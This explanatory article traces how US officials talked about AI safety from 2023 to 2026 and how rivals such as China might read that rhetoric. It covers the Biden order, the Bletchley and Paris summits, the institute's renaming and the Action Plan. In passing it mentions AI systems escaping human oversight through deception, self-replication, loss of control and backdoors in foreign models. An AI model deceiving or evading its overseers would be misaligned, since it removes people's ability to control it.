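# US official rhetoric dismissing AI safety in 2025 and how rivals read it

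## What did American officials say about AI danger before 2025, and who was listening?

Under President Joe Biden, American officials described artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology of great promise and great danger, and signed a statement about its potential for catastrophe. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, officials spoke of AI mainly as an opportunity and as a race that America had to win. The best-known example is Vice President JD Vance's speech at a summit in Paris that February. Foreign governments were listening, including China's, America's main rival in building advanced AI. Their conclusions matter because a government that thinks its rival will build dangerous systems regardless of the consequences may race harder or hold back.

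Outsiders cannot observe what those governments believed. They have speeches, orders, official accounts of meetings and press commentary, which are better evidence of what somebody wanted heard than of what anybody thought.

### Danger, rules and recklessness

AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether because people misuse them, for instance to design a pathogen, or because their makers can no longer control them. Catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Recklessness is a willingness to accept a high catastrophe risk in order to be first.

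Politicians may oppose AI regulation because they think the danger is small, or because they think it is real but expect laws written today to do nothing about it, so their opposition alone doesn't show how seriously they take the danger. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held something close to the second view. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the warning by hundreds of experts that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and spoke of an unlikely but extreme case in which humanity loses control of AI completely. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The government would instead spend £100 million on learning to test the systems.

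American usage made that kind of mistake easier. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger humanity's existence. Harris then asked whether it was also "existential" for an old person to lose a health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover all of these harms, as well as disinformation. That breadth is defensible, but it tied one phrase to engineered plagues, racial bias and false content online. By 2025 "AI safety" in American politics also stood for regulation and content moderation, so a foreigner who heard an official dismiss it had to guess which part the official meant.

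### Bletchley and the two institutes

Harris was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In its central passage, they agreed that "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best existing ones, could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The harm could come from deliberate misuse or from difficulty controlling systems whose behaviour departs from what people want.

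The Bletchley Declaration required little of the governments that signed it. They promised to share evidence, build policies suited to the risks and meet again, but they allowed for different approaches in different countries and endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation. The declaration still provides a baseline, because in November 2023 the American and Chinese governments publicly accepted the same description of the danger, including loss of control.

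Some people had wanted China left out of the U.K. AI Safety Summit. Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, considered China's presence an important step but left open whether cooperation with the United States would follow. The Chinese delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, offered more dialogue on AI safety with all sides, Reuters reported, and in the same speech insisted that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had raised the same two themes a few weeks earlier in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to stay under human control and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI. Chinese officials were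 thus already combining statements about safety with a complaint about obstruction.

The summit week also produced two government bodies for testing AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an existing taskforce, would examine new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias to a complete loss of human control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government admitted that the ability to build powerful systems was running ahead of the ability to make them safe.

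The American institute followed the same idea. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and gave it the job of evaluating the most advanced models and working with its British counterpart. Neither institute could forbid a company to release a model, so both depended on cooperation, which they got at first. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the British institute. The department reported that by late 2024 the American institute had a consortium of about 280 members and testing agreements with leading companies, and had completed one test of a new model before its release.

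### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main American document of the period, on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it alone. The order set out eight principles. The first was safety and security, and the others included support for workers, civil rights and privacy.

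The order's provisions on catastrophe were narrow and technical, and focused on "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines such a model as a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, or by escaping human oversight through deception. Companies developing these models had to report to the government their training plans, their protections for the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a system's dangerous behaviour.

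Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise rule, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second also had to report. A cluster running at that rate would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

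Under these reporting rules, a company above the threshold had to inform the government but could then keep building. If we judge how seriously a government takes catastrophe by how much it will sacrifice to restrain AI development, Biden's order showed fairly little concern. The order does show that officials had thought about loss of control in some detail, since it asked companies about tests for self-replication.

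Biden's order committed him to promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", of which China was the obvious one. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could read the order as both an invitation and a surveillance measure. The order opens by claiming that the speed of AI progress compels the United States to lead, so talk of American leadership did not begin with Trump.

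### Two meetings with China

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in California in November 2023 that their experts should discuss AI risk. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described a candid exchange on safety and said the American side had raised misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China’s readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024), recorded agreement that AI poses risks and a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. The meeting produced no joint statement or decision, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that none had been expected.

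The Commerce Department was in fact limiting China's access to advanced chips, and Biden had signed an order in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). In *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, the state-run Global Times cited observers who blamed an American "obsession" with treating AI as a field of competition.

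This is the containment reading, the view that American statements on AI serve to hold China back, whether or not they warn of risk. Chinese officials and state media were already voicing it in May 2024, when American officials still talked freely about AI danger, so a Chinese complaint about containment in 2025 is poor evidence that the new American tone had changed anyone's mind. A complaint that American statements show indifference to catastrophe, the recklessness reading, would be better evidence, because the Chinese government's accounts of its 2024 meetings with the Americans contain no such charge.

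The other meeting was between Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records their agreement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses nearly the same wording. China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

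Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the agreement ruled out something neither side was about to do and called it a good place to start, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement shows that the two governments could agree on a sentence about human control of AI during a quarrel over chips. At the meeting, Xi also attacked "small yard, high fences", the slogan for strict American controls on a short list of technologies, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported his warning that any attempt to contain China was "bound to fail".

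### January 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. It is one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), listed between an order on Covid vaccination requirements and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The reasons given at the top of the document are diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and AI appears only in the title of the revoked order. An observer could conclude that Trump wanted Biden's policies gone, but could learn very little about Trump's view of AI catastrophe.

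Three days later, Trump issued a two-page replacement, Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", with the stated aims of promoting human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump called for AI free of "engineered social agendas" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy.

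Trump's order does not contain the word "risk", and "safe" appears only once, in the title of the order he had just revoked. Trump neither denied that AI could cause a catastrophe nor said he was willing to risk one. The order included national security among its aims, so an official who wanted tests for bioweapons or cyberattacks could have justified them on that basis. The order does not mention the AI Safety Institute.

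### Who was listening

The January orders were aimed first at Americans. Voters who disliked diversity programmes could see their own complaint in the phrase about social agendas, and AI companies learned that the requirement to report their largest training runs no longer had a basis. Both groups could understand the president's message without a statement on loss of control.

Allies had a stake in American AI policy as both partners and competitors. Britain had built its AI safety institute to work with the American one, and Harris had told a London audience that American domestic rules were meant as a model for the world, so a change in those rules was bound to draw attention there. Sunak had boasted that British technology ranked third, behind only the United States and China, and had presented safe AI as a way to win jobs and investment. The European Union had passed an AI law in 2024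 that applied to American companies selling in Europe. A British or European official could hear "removing barriers" as a threat to joint safety work or as the start of a trade dispute.

Chinese officials had the hardest task of interpretation. They could see what the American government said and did, above all the chip controls, but not the intentions behind it. The January orders were equally consistent with a government that takes catastrophe seriously and thinks Biden's paperwork useless against it, one that has never given the matter much thought, and one that knows the danger and accepts the risk. Only the last is reckless in the strict sense, though this may not reassure a rival much, since the thoughtless government might build the same systems. The difference still matters for diplomacy, because evidence of danger could change the course of a government that has overlooked it but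 would have less effect on one that has already decided to take the risk.

Theories of signalling address how much words alone should influence a rival facing such a choice. Whatever those theories say, a careful analyst in Beijing would have wanted to know what American officials said when they addressed safety directly, and what happened to the institute that tested for the dangers. In the last week of January 2025, there was almost no evidence on either.

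## What did Vice President Vance say about AI safety in Paris?

Vance gave the new administration's first major speech on AI on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. He spoke for about fifteen minutes to heads of government and technology executives. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has the full transcript.

Vance played down AI safety in the speech by denying dangers, ranking them below other concerns and rejecting remedies. The only danger he flatly denied was that AI would replace workers.

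### Opportunity before safety

Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of the Bletchley summit. He thought conferences on new technology tended to be too risk-averse and that AI called for the opposite. In these remarks he ranked opportunity above risk without saying how large the risk was. Americans could also take the remarks as a rebuke of the Biden administration, since Kamala Harris had represented the United States at Bletchley.

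The French hosts had already moved some way in the same direction. They had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and Macron used the event to attract more than €109 billion of investment. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Vance clearly agreed with Macron about giving less attention to risk and more to opportunity. The academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, also welcomed the summit declaration's shift away from safety rhetoric about existential threats, although they thought the summit was a missed opportunity in other ways. Vance's opening therefore departed much more from Bletchley than from the rest of the Paris summit.

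Vance then listed four priorities: keeping American AI the world's "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and ensuring that its growth favours workers. None of the four addressed catastrophic risk. In *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), the law firm Mintz said it expected them to shape the coming AI Action Plan.

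Two of the priorities were aimed mainly at Americans. On bias, Vance recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. On work, he said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who spoke of the fear that it would "really miss the point". He did not mention bioweapons or loss of human control.

### European rules and the companies that want them

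Vance's message to European governments was about regulation. He asked them to show optimism and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He named two European Union laws: the Digital Services Act, which covers how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that he said imposed crushing compliance costs on small firms. He did not name the EU's AI Act, the one law specifically about AI. The remedies he rejected by name were therefore for problems other than AI catastrophe.

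In the same passage, Vance said that he wanted the internet to be a safe place, but that protecting a child from a predator was different from keeping an adult away from an opinion that a government calls misinformation. CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) quoted this as a sign of where AI safety ranked among Vance's priorities. But the remark was about online content, so it is little evidence of what he thought about dangerous AI systems.

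In remarks aimed at Silicon Valley, Vance also said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, the government should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. That suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business. But the danger may still be real, since a company can also profit from a rule against a genuine hazard.

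Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had once invited regulation partly because of "existential risk", according to an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Altman was in Paris that week, and his message had changed. He told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*.

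Vance's harshest line about safety came in a passage on energy. He complained that friendly countries were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids, then said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". In context this is mostly a criticism of European energy policy, and it ranks safety below construction. It is also the best evidence in the speech for the recklessness reading, because Vance belittled safety concerns without saying which ones he meant and spoke of AI as something to be won.

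About a minute later, he warned that overregulation could deter innovators from "taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". He presumably meant commercial risks, but a foreign analyst who feared a catastrophe could have quoted him accurately and drawn a darker conclusion.

### China, a sword and a caveat

Vance did warn that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He said that hostile foreign adversaries had used it to censor speech and watch their users, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence. He promised that the United States would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people".

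Vance never named China, but he mentioned subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took him to mean Beijing. Vance warned governments tempted by cheap Chinese technology that they would be chaining themselves to "an authoritarian master", and he told China that America would block its efforts, "full stop". He was affirming that AI posed a risk, and his remedy was to keep the technology from China. A Chinese official who already believed that American talk of AI danger was meant to contain China would have found nothing in this passage to change that view.

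Vance closed with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He put AI among the things "that could be conceived of as dangerous" and argued that holding back would endanger the project Lafayette and the American founders had begun. The comparison covers misuse but leaves out loss of control, the other danger that governments had recognised at Bletchley, because a sword cannot escape its owner's control.

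Vance then said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". "But focus matters", he added, and the focus now had to be on opportunity. He explicitly ranked safety second but did not dismiss it. This caveat deserves as much weight as the line about hand-wringing, since Vance chose to say both. But he gave no example of a concern that should remain and did not say who would deal with it. His remarks were compatible with either continuing or ending government tests of whether models can help make bioweapons.

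Most reports left the caveat out, including Adamson and Madhani's story for the Associated Press, Hallam's for Deutsche Welle, the Agence France-Presse report and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The BBC said Vance wanted "pro-growth AI policies" put before safety. That is a fair summary of his position, but he did not make that comparison in the sentence about pro-growth policies. CyberScoop noted that he had not completely ignored safety, but supported this with the remark about the internet.

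Vance's supporters left out the caveat too, so hostility to him doesn't explain the omission. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), by Wesley Hodges of the conservative Heritage Foundation, was one of the few pieces to quote it. An embassy with a transcript could read the whole speech, but anyone who relied on the news agencies got a harsher version than the one Vance delivered.

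### The statement that America and Britain did not sign

About sixty governments and regional bodies, including China, signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The signatories called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", for wider access to the technology and for attention to its environmental cost. The concrete steps were modest and included a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

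The American government gave no official reason for not signing the summit statement, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal publication. CSIS cited reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Hallam looked for the reasons in Vance's speech. That is a plausible guess at what the administration thought, but Vance did not discuss the statement in the speech. Amit Elazari, who runs the policy intelligence company OpenPolicy and attended the summit, told CyberScoop that the administration was still working out its own policy and would naturally hesitate to sign international agreements.

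A spokesperson told the BBC that the British government agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington and said it had acted in the national interest. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

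Britain's stated objection was that the statement did too little about security, while the United States reportedly objected to how much it did about other issues. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with in the text.

The US refusal to sign the summit statement is weak evidence of indifference to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on extreme AI risks, had urged countries not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious. Signing didn't show much concern either, since the signatories promised so little. The refusal still looked awkward, because China joined most of Europe in endorsing "safe" AI while the United States stayed out.

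### Defenders and critics at home

Vance's American defenders praised him for rejecting regulation. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the free-market R Street Institute called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and said that groups at earlier summits had wanted to slow or pause AI development. It argued that Europe's many layers of rules had discouraged investment there, and that autocratic governments would fill the gap if such rules also held back American companies. R Street also thought the speech left room for cooperation with Europe, because Vance had offered partnership to countries that would change course.

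Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Richards wanted risk-based rules that relied mainly on existing law, and used Vance's speech to foreign leaders to criticise state AI bills in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia.

These defenders may well be right about the costs of European regulation. But neither R Street nor Richards argued that a catastrophe was unlikely or said how the government should prevent one. Elazari came closer when she told CyberScoop that safety and security measures still had a role where they served national competitiveness, for instance by preventing intellectual property theft. On that view, some of the work could survive if officials described it differently.

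The best-known American critic was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called the summit as a whole a "missed opportunity". His statement, as Euronews (2025) quoted it, asked for more attention to the need for democracies to keep the lead, the risks of AI and the coming economic upheaval. Vance would have agreed with the first. Amodei was blunter on the podcast *Hard Fork*, in an exchange that Reece (2025) transcribed. He told public officials and company leaders to be careful what they said, because people would look back in 2026 and 2027 and some of those at the conference would "look like fools". In a later statement from Anthropic, however, Amodei supported Vance's position on making the most of beneficial AI while minimising harm.

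Others found the change of subject alarming. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that short-term economic needs had displaced safety concerns, including the fear that AI might eventually destroy humanity. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, who was mainly concerned with elections, saw no conflict between basic safeguards and competing with other countries. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a NATO commander, gave the strongest warning in the Associated Press report, saying that people must find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything". Researchers discussed loss of control at length at the summit's side events, but CSIS found that leaders had mostly left it out of their speeches.

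### What Vance said afterwards

Vance talked more freely about the dangers of AI in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). He remained optimistic about work, saying that cash machines had not eliminated bank tellers and that truck drivers might get more sleep. But he was worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". Teenagers might come to prefer chatbots to people, which he thought could be "profoundly dark and negative", and the world might very soon find that cybersecurity no longer existed.

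He had also read the paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. *AI 2027* describes a race between American and Chinese developers that can end in human extinction. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

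Vance did not mention loss of control in Paris. In his later reply to Douthat, he did not dispute Douthat's premise and worried about what China would do. The reply is some evidence that he had thought about the danger. Because it was unscripted, it is probably a slightly better guide to his beliefs than a prepared speech, though he knew the public would hear it.

It is less clear whether the answer was reassuring. Vance's stated objection was to pausing alone, so a Chinese reader could infer that he might consider a pause if China joined, but also that evidence of danger alone would not stop the Americans. Vance did not propose talks with China or say what would persuade him that China had stopped. He suggested instead that the Catholic Church could offer the moral leadership on AI that the American government was not equipped to provide.

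He returned to the moral side of AI in 2026. In May, he told NBC News that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, with its warnings about unrestrained AI, was "very profound" (Political Wire, 2026). He told graduating Air Force cadets that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions, according to NBC News' *Vance warns AI shouldn’t outrank humans in war*. Biden and Xi had agreed on that principle for nuclear weapons, and Vance extended it to the battlefield in general. By September, he was speaking of "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted this remark with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres.

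## Did the renamed institute and the AI Action Plan drop safety work or only the word?

Vance had not said in Paris whether the government would go on testing models for dangerous abilities. Most of the answer came in the Commerce Department's announcement on 3 June 2025 that it was renaming the AI Safety Institute, and in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July. Officials mostly dropped the word "safety" but kept the work, at least on misuse of AI, and in July they added research on understanding and controlling models. But they required almost nothing of AI companies, and they tied the testing closely to competition with China.

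### How the institute lost "safety"

The institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the change was days away, and that an early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same duties as before. Two days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained at an awards ceremony why people might want such a body: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. So in late May Lutnick did not object to testing models for safety or to using the word.

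A week after the ceremony, he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His tone had hardened, and he complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

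Lutnick's complaint about regulation is odd, because the institute has no power to regulate anybody. His complaint about "censorship" is even harder to match to its work. The closest match is its work on synthetic content. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* notes that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, spoke in 2024 about watermarking, which helps people tell AI-made material from the real thing, and about reducing the risks of models. Lutnick was probably attacking "AI safety" in Harris's broad sense, which included disinformation. A foreign reader could easily have taken him to mean that national security was a bad reason to restrain AI developers, although in his next sentence he said that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards".

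The list of duties below the quotation is much better evidence of policy. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might endanger national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order had covered much the same ground.

Lutnick's department did not list loss of control among the risks in American systems. The words "such as" leave room for it, but "demonstrable" suggests a focus on dangers that tests have already shown. There is a decent argument for that focus, since a small testing body should perhaps stick to what it can measure. Still, Biden's order had dealt with loss of control, and the department did want CAISI to look for covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems.

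Several of CAISI's duties concerned foreign AI and foreign governments. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and assess "the state of international AI competition". It would search adversaries' systems for backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider manipulate a system. Abroad, it would represent American interests "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Nextgov identified the work against foreign regulation as a new task. The department also said CAISI would regularly work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls.

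An analyst in Beijing would have seen the renamed institute as a testing body that graded Chinese models, lobbied against other countries' rules and worked beside the officials who decide which chips China may buy. That strongly supports the reading that Washington wants to contain China. The document gives much less support to the reading that Washington is reckless, because a government unconcerned about catastrophe would have little reason to keep testing whether its own companies' models could help someone make biological weapons.

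Some Americans who wanted safety work to continue were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." The group had an interest in describing the change that way, but the list of duties largely supports that description.

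### What the centre kept and what it lost

The renaming did less harm than the shortage of people and money. The administration had already left the institute out of the Paris summit in February, according to Axios, so the government's experts on testing AI were absent when Vance set out the administration's position. By June, CIO Dive was reporting concern about the loss of important staff and proposed cuts to the budget of the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, praised the emphasis on voluntary testing and asked the administration to work with Congress to make sure CAISI had the resources for it.

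The centre still has very little funding. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain spends more even though its AI companies are far smaller than America's.

The testing agreements fared better. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, and it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. All of them allow the government to examine models before public release. The centre therefore had access to more companies than the Biden-era institute had when it was renamed. But it is unclear how much the 2025 policy contributed to this. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering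 closer oversight of new models, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) linked it to a more recent change of mood in Washington.

Work with other governments continued too, under names that omit "safety". The network of AI safety institutes that the Biden administration launched in San Francisco in 2024 is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and it has published key practices for measuring AI. NIST also records a joint exercise that CAISI and the British institute ran after both had changed their names. At home, NIST removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and researchers in May 2026. According to The National (2026), NIST said that the group had "newly expanded goals", including the adoption of AI, and that the change would help carry out the Action Plan. The White House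 had been using the shorter name since July 2025.

The models that NIST names in its summaries of CAISI's evaluations since the renaming are all Chinese: several from DeepSeek in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the company Z.ai. CAISI's agreements with American companies also cover tests of their models before release, but a foreign reader could see only the public evaluations of Chinese models and had to trust the Americans about the rest.

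In 2026 the centre had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired that person within days, according to ABC News. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department official described his appointment as temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, was still running the centre as well.

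The centre was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which puts "advancing innovation" ahead of standards. The name changed because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and, in Executive Order 14434, told agencies to use it. NASA accordingly retitled an old explainer, now Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). In this usage the term covers all AI, so the centre did not acquire a new mission to deal with machines cleverer than people.

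The White House has meanwhile taken a closer interest in the renamed institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, said that three of the institute's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings that displeased the technology industry. Others thought that officials closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. It is too early to tell, and both could be right.

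The more important change for foreigners is that the centre has published less about what it finds. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre's reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that same month but disclosed neither the text nor the measures it would use. There is a clear reason for secrecy when a test shows how a model could help somebody make a weapon. But secrecy also makes the tests much less reassuring, because rivals cannot learn from unpublished results whether the Americans looked for a danger or what they did when they found one.

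The centre still does some work on AI risks. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a test of models' chemical risks, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A month later the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example to make a pathogen, and it is what a government worried about misuse most needs to measure. Another recent document covers preparing for incidents while companies train and test models. That subject is closer to loss of control than any of the risks Lutnick's department listed in June 2025.

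As of late 2026, the centre tests frontier models before release where companies agree, assesses Chinese models and writes guidance. It has no permanent director, and no law yet establishes it. The House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can remake the centre as easily as Lutnick did.

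### "Our roadmap to victory"

The Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January, is longer and more important than Lutnick's statement. It is the closest thing to a complete account of American AI policy in 2025. The first sentence of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". On the preceding page, Trump calls it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Kratsios signed the introduction with David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser. They compared the contest to the space race and promised "our roadmap to victory".

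The comparison with the space race is a poor one because that race had a recognisable finish, when Americans stood on the moon, while the White House never described what winning at AI would look like. It said only that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Trey Herr made this point for the Atlantic Council, writing that without knowing where the race is going, it will be hard to say when America has won or whether the prize was worth what it gave up. The further difficulty for a rival is that if victory means permanent dominance, the Americans would never have reason to slow down.

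In late 2026, the home page of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* still described a race that "we intend to win". It also repeated the claim about the largest ecosystem, with super intelligence in place of AI.

The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the Action Plan. In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio used the word "dangerous" once, to describe the Biden administration's actions on AI. They quoted Vance's warning in Paris that heavy regulation would paralyse a promising technology. But the last of their three principles, after the interests of workers and freedom from ideological bias, was one that Vance had barely touched. Under it, the government must stop criminals and adversaries from misusing or stealing advanced AI, and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". They wrote that this would require "constant vigilance".

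None of this is reckless in the strict sense, but the White House never discussed how much risk it would take to be first. It named no danger for which America would accept a delay, so foreign readers had to infer its attitude to risk from the recommendations.

### Where the White House took risk seriously

The summary page for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* lists thirty sections. By a generous count, seven or eight deal mainly with harm AI might do or with securing AI systems, and three of those matter most here.

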